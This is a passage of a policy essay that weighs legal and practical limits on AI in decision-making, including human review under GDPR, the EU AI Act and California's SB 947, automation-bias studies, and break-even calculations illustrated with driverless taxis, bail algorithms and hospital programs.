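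The weak point in the GDPR's rule is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up review departments with little power. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement doesn't count. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lawyer can therefore challenge a sham review, but the applicant first has to find out that it was a sham, and she has no easy way to learn how long anyone looked at her file.

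Article 14 of the AI Act is weaker than its title, "Human oversight", suggests. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even then, the law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most damage.

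Article 14 also isn't binding yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service before the new start date, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A benefits office that installs an appeals program this autumn and doesn't change the program's design much could have almost four years before Article 14 applies.

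Even then, the Act won't settle whether the program may decide hardship. According to *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law*, the Act does not directly address public bodies' use of AI for discretionary decisions, so that remains largely a matter for national law. *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, allows AI to support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides how courts interpret the law but doesn't create a duty by itself. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI).

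The newest rule is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Employers must comply from 1 July 2027. The law forbids them to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

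National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her. The rule works here because the reviewer consulted information the program hadn't seen. But the statute also lets him corroborate the decision with the same data the program used. If he only recounts the absences on her timecards, he will get the same number and may think he has done his duty. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final law omits that requirement, which was probably the most useful part of the review.

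### How well people review a machine's decisions

All these rules assume that a person can tell when the machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that, on the available evidence, people can't do what the policies ask. He argues that such policies can make matters worse by making faulty algorithms look legitimate and letting agencies and vendors avoid blame. Yet *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default in US public-sector AI policy, from the White House's framework to state bills.

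Newer experiments mostly support Green. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, while the others scored 85%. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and had about twelve minutes per case. The trial was small and the patients were invented, but it suggests that training people to "remain aware" of automation bias isn't enough.

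Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job applicants with the help of a simulated AI that favoured one race. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. With a severely biased one, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI may have seemed harmless in any single case. A reviewer who sees one file at a time could likewise miss a bias that is visible only across hundreds of files.

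In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, which was secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Appeals differ from puzzles, and an experienced officer knows things that these participants didn't, but he also has far less time than the doctors had.

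Suppose the benefits office asks one officer to confirm 400 of the program's draft decisions in an eight-hour day. If he works without a break, he has 72 seconds for each case. At 240 words a minute, he can read 288 words in that time, but the woman's letter alone may be 500 words long.

Disagreeing with the program also takes longer than agreeing. If 20 of the drafts are wrong and each reversal takes ten minutes to write up, reversing all 20 takes 200 minutes and leaves him 42 seconds to read each file. If his manager counts the cases he closes, a careful officer will look slow.

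A reviewer may also overturn decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct decisions that he spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*), or *c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If a program makes 20 errors in 400 decisions, a human reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the share of errors he corrects is more than 19 times the share of good decisions he spoils. If he corrects 30% of the errors and spoils 2% of the good decisions, he removes six errors and adds between seven and eight. If the program improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the first share must be more than 99 times the second. So as programs get better, human review becomes harder to defend as a way of catching mistakes, and the case for it has to rest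 more on mercy, role-reversibility or having somebody to answer for the decision.

Those reasons require the officer to decide the case, which takes time. At twelve minutes each, one officer can decide 40 cases a day, so 400 cases a day need ten officers. If the program may grant the strongest 160 on its own, the other 240 need six. If the office pays for fewer than six, its officers can't properly decide all of those cases, even if its policy requires them to.

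The office can test how well its officers catch the program's mistakes. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener spots them. The office could add ten wrong decisions a week to the officers' cases and count how many they catch, provided it removes the planted decisions before any letter goes out. This is more informative than counting how often officers overrule the program, since a low rate may mean that the program is excellent or that officers aren't checking its decisions. For a sample of cases, officers could also record their own decisions before seeing the program's.

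Walter (2023) argues that people should monitor AI only in uses where someone has shown that their monitoring prevents harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the algorithm. Requiring such evidence seems right where the human's role is to catch errors. It is less clearly right for a criminal court, where citizens might want a human judge even if she corrected none of the machine's mistakes.

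### Licensing and staged admission

A licence lets a system into a role after it passes tests. This suits driving, since collisions are easy to count and a company can accumulate millions of miles of driving. It is poorly suited to court judging, because people haven't agreed on which sentences are correct, so there is no standard to test against. For a system that manages farm animals, the tests should check the health of the animals' eyes, lungs and feet as well as their weight.

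The AI Act uses a form of licensing called conformity assessment, which is meant to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the supplier does the assessment itself, without an independent examiner. Licensing also needs a standard to test against. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

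A licence covers what the examiners tested. If the supplier later changes the model, the licence may describe a system that no longer exists, so the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Small updates are harder to deal with, because ten of them may add up to a different program even if none is substantial on its own.

Staged admission continues to collect evidence after the system enters the role. The benefits program might first decide appeals in secret while officers make the real decisions, so that the office can compare the two. It might then grant strong appeals in one town, and later in every town. The office would write down in advance what ends the trial, such as more than two wrong decisions in a checked sample of 100. The AI Act partly provides for this. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale, authorities can order a withdrawal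 or recall, and a "regulatory sandbox" lets a supplier develop and test a system under an authority's supervision.

Early stages usually find common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault appears once in 1,000 cases, a first stage of 500 cases has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing it. Stages also work only if the office can go back. By the third year, it may have let its officers go and given up the building they worked in, and then it will not withdraw the system even when the conditions for withdrawal are met. To keep withdrawal possible, the office has to keep enough trained officers to take the work back, and pay for them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

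### Design rules, disclosure and liability

Milder limits let the system hold the role but affect how developers build it, what people know about it, or who pays when it does harm.

A *restriction on design* can set a limit that no instruction overrides, such as a maximum ammonia level in the poultry shed. The EU's new ban on sexual images works partly in this way. A supplier may sell a general image generator only if it has reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The Omnibus's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Several laws on companion chatbots also restrict design. The advantage is that one change protects everyone who uses any copy, at any hour, without a reviewer on duty. The weakness, which the argument from conduct identifies, is that someone has to foresee the harm. A limit on ammonia does nothing for birds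 that are suffering from the heat. Determined users may also find a way round the safeguards, and the Omnibus requires suppliers to correct misuse that they observe or learn about.

*Disclosure* means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that one helped make a decision about them. The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, though some image and text generators already on sale have until December to mark their output. SB 947 requires employers to give written notice when they relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The notice must name a human contact, and the employee can ask which of her data the system used.

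Disclosure suits an AI translator. A reader who sees "machine translation, not checked" can pay for a human translator if the letter matters. Disclosure does little for someone who has no alternative, and nothing for an infant or a hen. People may also stop reading notices if they see too many. Partly for this reason, California's Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have required employers to give notice when they used AI. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025) quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says the narrower bill he later signed dropped most uses outside discipline and dismissal, and required notice after use instead of before.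 A dismissed employee now learns about the program only after she has lost her job, which helps her contest the decision but gives her no chance to correct her record before it is made.

*Liability* leaves companies free to use a system but makes them pay for the harm it does. It suits cases in which money can put things right and the victim can prove who caused the damage, such as a mistranslated contract. The EU has made such claims easier with a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies know their own systems better than any regulator, so liability can lead them to take precautions that others would not have thought of.

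But a company will compare the expected cost of liability with the cost of taking care. SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $100 of a manager's time and one violation in ten leads to a penalty, skipping the review costs an expected $50 and saves $100. The statute partly offsets this incentive. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and once an employee shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. When animals are harmed, liability can protect their owner instead of them. The farmer owns the chickens, so the law treats him as the victim if the program kills them, and he has no loss to claim for if they suffer but reach full weight.

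### The reasons lawmakers give

None of these laws gives a lack of empathy as its reason. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Omnibus calls the practices that Article 5 prohibits particularly harmful and abusive, and contrary to EU values. MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that the sponsor of SB 947, Senator Jerry McNerney, called for safeguards against harm to workers and wanted AI to remain a tool under human control. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that Newsom spoke of "putting people at the center" when he signed the bill.

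A law he signed on the same day comes closer. AB 1979 prevents hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. The law protects judgement as part of a professional's job, without finding that machines lack it. The protection comes with the licence, regardless of whether the professional is wise.

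These laws therefore aren't precedents for excluding AI because it lacks empathy. Fear of inaccurate machines doesn't fully explain them either, since Article 22 would still apply to a program that never made a mistake, and Recital 61 contains no exception for one that outperforms judges. They fit better with the view that some decisions should belong to people however well a machine makes them. Legislators may also avoid the word "empathy" because a court can establish whether a manager opened the personnel file much more easily than whether he cared.

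Animals hardly appear in any of this. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. If a ventilation program killed 20,000 chickens, that could qualify as serious harm to property, but if it inflamed their eyes for six weeks and they still sold at full price, that probably wouldn't count as a serious incident.

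The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes slightly further. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), mentions non-human welfare in an appendix, among examples of wider risks for developers to consider. It isn't one of the four risks that the code singles out, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber attacks, and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The safety chapter also covers only the few companies with the most advanced models, so it doesn't apply to a firm that sells a simple controller for poultry sheds.

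### Slower adoption

A society can also limit how fast AI systems enter roles without closing any role to them. Leo XIV discusses the case for going more slowly in paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that the pope was discussing a pause long before the public argument about one in September 2026. Much of that argument was about developing more powerful models. A society can slow adoption separately, since a hospital can wait a year to introduce an AI system whatever the laboratories do.

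It differs from staged admission because the pace doesn't depend only on how one system performs. Even after a program has passed every test, nurses have to learn when to distrust it, patients have to learn where to complain, and somebody has to notice which skills the staff are losing. All of this takes longer if twelve other programs arrive in the same year.

In the example of the choking patients in 500 hospitals, a slower pace would remove most of the risk of a disaster without raising the expected number of missed cases that year. The expected number is five whether all the hospitals use nurses or all use the program, but the program has a 1% chance of missing all 500 cases. If only 25 hospitals install it at first, they miss an expected 0.25 cases and the nurses in the other 475 miss about 4.75, so the total is still five. But if the program does have the blind spot, about 30 men come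 to harm instead of 500, and the supplier has a chance to fix the program before the other hospitals buy it.

The result depends on the program being no better than the nurses on average. If the chance of a blind spot were only 0.1%, installing the program everywhere would harm an expected 0.5 men a year. Keeping it out of 475 hospitals for a year would then harm about four more men than necessary. These men would be hard to identify afterwards, because their hospitals would record them as ordinary cases that a busy nurse had missed.

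A delay is also useful only if somebody uses the time. The Omnibus gave companies and authorities 16 months or more to finish their standards and prepare their inspectors, but it postponed the safeguards and let companies keep installing the systems. A hospital board that votes for a year's delay should decide at the same meeting what has to happen during that year, such as training the night staff and testing the program on cases the cleaners have invented, and who will report back at the end.

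## How to weigh a limit against the benefits lost

If a hospital board keeps the tablet program off its wards, it still has to look after the patients who would have used it. The nurse will reach some of them, others will lie awake, and a few will type their fears into a chatbot on their own phones. The board will choose badly if it compares the program with an ideal nurse who is never tired and has only one patient, rather than with what these patients would get without the program.

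In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, its head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people make this mistake about driverless cars, expecting them to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human driving record. Supporters of a system can make the opposite mistake by comparing it with the worst humans, or with nothing when a decent alternative exists.

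### The break-even ratio

Suppose that a share *q* of the people who use a system benefit from it and a share *p* come to harm. If a limit keeps the system out, a share *a* benefit from the substitute and a share *e* come to harm anyway. Let *B* be how good one benefit is and *H* how bad one harm is. Per person, the system is then worth *qB* − *pH* and the limit *aB* − *eH*, so the limit does better when

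*aB* − *eH* > *qB* − *pH*, or (*p* − *e*)*H* > (*q* − *a*)*B*.

If *p* is larger than *e*, dividing both sides gives

*H*/*B* > (*q* − *a*)/(*p* − *e*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*. The limit does more good than harm only if preventing one harm outweighs losing that many benefits.

Here is an example with invented figures. The hospital has 10,000 patients a year, the benefit is a decent night's sleep, and the harm is a fall that breaks a bone. With the program, 30% of patients sleep well and 0.2% break a bone in a fall, some because they were typing to a tablet instead of ringing for help to reach the toilet. With only the nurse, 10% sleep well and 0.1% break a bone. Under the limit, 2,000 fewer patients sleep well and 10 fewer break a bone each year, so the break-even ratio is 0.20/0.001 = 200.

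The board only has to decide whether a broken bone is more than 200 times as bad as a good night's sleep is good, not exactly how bad it is. A broken hip can leave an old man in pain for months and unable to live alone, so many members would probably say yes and keep the program out.

Their answer depends heavily on *e*, the harm that happens without the program:

| Share harmed under the limit (*e*) | Broken bones the limit prevents per 10,000 patients | Break-even ratio |
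|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 15 | 133 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 |
| 0.15% | 5 | 400 |
| 0.19% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.2% | 0 | None, since the limit only costs sleep |

If patients fall almost as often with an overworked nurse as with the program, the limit prevents one broken bone but takes away 2,000 good nights, and the same members might vote the other way. But often nobody has collected the figure for *e*. The supplier logs every conversation with the program, but when a patient lies awake and then falls on the way to the toilet, the only record is an ordinary accident report.

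A trial may not settle the matter either. Suppose the hospital follows 10,000 patients with the program and 10,000 without it, and counts 20 broken bones in the first group and 10 in the second. Allowing for chance, the true difference could lie between about −1 and 21 per 10,000 (a 95% confidence interval). At the top of that range the break-even ratio is just under 100, and at the bottom the limit prevents no harm. The board should work out the ratio for several plausible values and see whether its decision changes.

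The substitute may also be a mixture. Suppose 60% of patients get enough of the nurse's time and fall at a rate of 0.05%, 30% get nobody and fall at 0.15%, and 10% use a chatbot on their phones and fall at 0.4%. Then *e* is 0.115%, and the chatbot users account for about a third of the falls. A board that assumed every excluded patient would get a nurse would overestimate what its limit achieves.

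### A driver that feels nothing

Driverless taxis are a good test of the method, because few people think the software feels anything for pedestrians and there is a lot of data on how it drives. Waymo runs them in several US cities.

The main peer-reviewed study comes from Waymo's own research programme. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places and on the same types of road. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Collisions causing injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

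The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body separate from Waymo, did its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports that companies must file and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting every report would have overstated the cars' crash rate relative to people's, because people leave about half of their crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

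Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 60% to 76%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven fewer miles.

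According to newer figures on Waymo's website, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. For San Francisco alone it reports 90% fewer injury crashes, a much bigger advantage than IIHS found there. Waymo and IIHS count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts the human figure towards the busier districts where its taxis mostly drive and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show that the size of the advantage depends on how the human crash rate is calculated.

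Here *p* is 0.67 and *e* is 3.77. Because *p* is smaller than *e*, there is no break-even ratio. Banning the taxis would add about three injury crashes per million miles and also take away the rides. To justify a ban, its supporters would have to cite a different harm or assume a different replacement for the taxis.

One possible problem is that many of these taxis have no passenger to injure when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an unreviewed paper, finds that the taxi was empty in 52% of driverless crashes, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash hurts someone. This weakens claims that driverless crashes are less likely to hurt someone, but it can't reverse the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If half of Waymo's miles were empty and all of its injury crashes happened on the other half, the rate for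 occupied taxis would double and still be little more than a third of the human rate.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that human drivers are the wrong standard because public transport is much safer than any car. It cites Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. We can include buses in the calculation by assuming that injuries follow the same tenfold ratio, though that is only a guess. Bus passengers would then suffer about 0.38 injuries per million miles, fewer than Waymo's 0.67. On these figures, a ban on Waymo's taxis would reduce injuries only if more than nine in ten of the miles now travelled in them went by bus rather than by private car or human-driven taxi. Better buses might attract that many people, but a city can pay for better buses without banning the taxis.

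Streetsblog also lists harms that crash counts omit, such as taxis that park in bicycle lanes or block emergency vehicles. It reports that Waymo's taxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds to congestion. A fair comparison would include all of these harms, although extra miles alone couldn't cancel the safety benefit, because a Waymo taxi would have to drive more than five miles for each mile it replaced to have as many injury crashes.

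The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo says that its other research has compared its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but that nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right comparison for deciding whether to admit the taxis, because a ban would put average drivers back on the road. The alert driver is more useful for deciding how good the company should be able to make its software. Waymo says that these figures don't establish whether its taxis are "safe enough".

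It's harder to show that the taxis save lives. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human driving in the US causes about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study would produce fewer than one death, so even a record with no deaths wouldn't show that the taxis are safer. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 224 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the human one, and a single death, whoever caused it, raises this to about 354 million. Waymo also reports fewer serious-injury crashes, 0.01 per million miles against 0.21 for human drivers, but these figures count injuries and deaths together. It's reasonable to infer from fewer serious crashes that the taxis save lives, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

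### Why bail is harder

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. In simulations, courts that followed the program could cut what the paper calls crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

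The machine seems to do better here too, but the evidence is weaker. People find out when a taxi hits somebody, but not when a judge jails a woman who would have come back for her trial, because she never gets the chance. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, since cases were assigned more or less at random, but they still had to estimate what many of the jailed defendants would have done.

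The simulation also assumed that courts would do what the program recommended. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied what happened in Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. A court therefore has to compare at least three arrangements: the judge alone, the program alone, and the judge with the program. Courts usually adopt the last, and a good result for the program alone doesn't show how well the combination works.

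People also disagree much more about what counts as a good result in bail decisions than in taxi rides. Passengers and pedestrians all want the taxi not to crash. A defendant denied bail loses her liberty so that other people will be safer, and *H*/*B* then measures how much one person loses for someone else's benefit. The calculation can show how many days in jail prevent one crime, but people who agree on that figure can still disagree about whether it justifies jailing her. As Tasioulas pointed out, a forecast of risk also leaves out the effect on her dependants.

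### What the sum leaves out

A total can hide who bears the harm. In the hospital example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are confused, and they suffer eight of the ten extra falls but get only 100 of the 2,000 extra good nights. Their break-even ratio is 100/8, or 12.5 good nights per fall, while for everybody else it is 1,900/2, or 950. The board could give the tablets only to patients who aren't confused, which is better than giving them to everyone or to no one.

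Driverless taxis can harm people who never chose to ride in one. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a taxi in Austin that stopped for a school bus and messaged a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. In Santa Monica, another taxi hit a child who had run into the road, and she had minor injuries.

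In this case, people outside the taxis seem to gain too. Waymo reports seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would expect from human drivers, and nine with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The benefit goes to unknown people who were spared a crash, not to the child in Santa Monica. Someone can think the company owes her compensation without opposing its service, because what she is owed doesn't depend on whether the taxis do more good than harm overall.

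A single value for *H* also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the harm. Permanent harm is a reason to wait for better evidence, but deaths under the limit are permanent too. If a drunk driver kills a cyclist while regulators wait, they are much less likely to be blamed for her death than for one caused by a faulty self-driving taxi.

Loss of *skill* changes the figures over time. Suppose the hospital installs the program and the nurses lose practice at settling frightened patients and noticing who is about to get up. After five years, the share of patients who would fall without the program has risen from 0.1% to 0.18%. This raises the break-even ratio from 200 to 1,000, so the case for a limit looks much weaker even though the program has not improved. A board reviewing its decision should therefore consider both the current value of *e* and its value before the program was installed,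 and include the cost of retraining.

*Animals* are usually left out of the calculation. Waymo's injury figures count only people, as do the figures for human drivers. If we count only people in the poultry shed, a limit on the ventilation program has no benefit, so it is never worth it. But the same method can count the birds. Suppose the program saves the farmer $400 a batch and gives 2,000 more birds inflamed eyes for six weeks. The limit then costs 20 cents for each bird it spares. People disagree about how much a chicken's pain matters, but anyone who would keep the program has to think that sparing a chicken six weeks of sore eyes isn't worth 20 cents.

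### Expected value, precaution and rights

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The next day it suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026). Waymo's good injury figures were not evidence against the hazard, because they compare driving on surface streets only.

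How a state should decide such a case depends on what it does with the numbers. Suppose human taxi drivers kill ten people a year on its freeways, of whom on average 0.5 are road workers. Driverless taxis would kill four, including 0.2 road workers. But each year there is also a 2% chance of a fault that sends the taxis into construction zones and kills 50 road workers before the company can stop the fleet. (All these figures are invented.)

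*Expected value* multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The driverless taxis would cause 4 + 0.02 × 50 = 5 expected deaths a year, half as many as the human drivers, so the state should let them onto every freeway. The two options would cause equal expected deaths only if the chance of the fault were 12%.

*Precaution* puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something that may cause serious and permanent harm. Under this rule, the state should keep the taxis off all freeways until the company shows that the fault can't happen or that it can stop the fleet in time. On the same figures, each year of waiting would lead to five more expected deaths.

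Treating *rights as fixed constraints* means some things may not be done to a person however much others gain. The taxis would raise expected deaths from 0.5 to 1.2 a year among road workers and lower them from 9.5 to 3.8 among everyone else. Someone who thinks workers have a right not to have their risk doubled to benefit passengers would forbid this, but would not object to the taxis on freeways without construction. So the state should let the taxis in and route them around construction zones.

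Each rule has a known weakness. An expected-value calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a fleet-wide fault will appear next year. Precaution is selective unless people also apply it to the alternative, and human drivers would fail a test that required proof of safety in advance. A right never to face any extra risk would forbid almost everything, even a new bus route, which slightly raises the risk to people who live along it. Defenders of rights therefore have to say which risks are large or unfair enough to count.

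The rules also suit different problems. Expected value is a good guide when people have measured the risks and everyone affected has roughly the same chance of gaining, which is nearly true of city streets. Precaution makes more sense when the worst outcome is permanent, its probability is unknown and waiting will produce evidence. Rights are most convincing when an official deliberately harms a person. For example, no reduction in crime, whether 24.7% or 50%, would justify jailing a defendant without a hearing.

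It's worth looking for a narrower limit before choosing between the rules. Routing the taxis around construction zones satisfies the rights objection and keeps most of the expected benefit. If the fault can only cause harm in those zones, the detour also avoids the disaster that precaution is meant to prevent. The drawbacks are some longer journeys and any harm human drivers cause on the stretches the taxis avoid.

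### What the public accepts

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The dislike was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray tried three remedies, including limiting the machine to giving advice. Some helped, but the dislike was hard to remove.

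Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied many more uses of AI, 100 in total. Their 589 participants were Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each use. Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use they rated: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability.

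| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "reduces accountability" | Ticked "unnatural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Robot that cares for children | 1.89 | 86% | 47% | 78% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% | 46% |
| Judge in small claims | 2.64 | 68% | 67% | 50% |
| Car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 38% | 28% |
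| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% | 20% |

Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation between uses in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so people seem to object to some uses for reasons that a better safety record would not remove. For uses by organisations, reduced accountability was a significant predictor even after accounting for the other four qualities, which fits the argument that somebody should answer for a decision.

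The 91.4% figure describes averages over about 70 people, which smooth out their disagreements. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance. The same participants also gave both sets of answers, so someone may tick "risky" for driverless cars because they already dislike them. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the qualities predicted 46.6%, which is about half the headline figure but still a strong result for a psychological survey.

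A lack of empathy wasn't one of the study's five qualities, so the study can't show how much it matters to people. The childcare robot's high score for "unnatural" may partly reflect its lack of empathy.

### How much public preferences should count

The driverless car result shows why a decision-maker can't simply adopt the average survey answer. Ninety-four per cent of respondents ticked "risky", yet the evidence is that Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The answers aren't exactly wrong, since a driverless car can kill someone, but respondents were asked only whether the use is risky, not whether it is riskier than a human driver. A preference that people would drop after seeing both crash rates should count for less than one they would keep.

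People who had used AI more found its uses somewhat more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30). Either using AI changes people's minds or people who already like it use it more, and a survey taken at one time can't show which. If using AI changes people's minds, an agency that bans a use because people dislike it may be keeping them from the experience that would lead them to accept it. If not, a company that expects opposition to fade may be disappointed.

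Other preferences don't depend on facts about safety. Someone may know that a program sentences defendants more consistently than judges do and still want a person to do it. Such views should count in deciding who passes sentence, because in a democracy that decision depends partly on what citizens want done in their name. They should count for less when the people who hold them aren't affected and the people who are affected would choose the system. If most voters find an AI tablet on a hospital ward unnatural, but patients who know what it is want one at night, the hospital's board has a good reason to listen to the patients.

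Unease can itself be a harm. If a tenth of patients sleep worse because they know a program is watching their monitors, the board should subtract that lost sleep from the program's benefits. But it should not count the same unease again as a separate argument from public opinion.

A survey doesn't represent those who can't answer it, such as animals. Of the 100 uses of AI that Eriksson and colleagues asked people to rate, the only one that mentions an animal is merging a pet with AI to make it more intelligent, which people rated 1.77.

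## A worked case: chatbots for therapy and companionship

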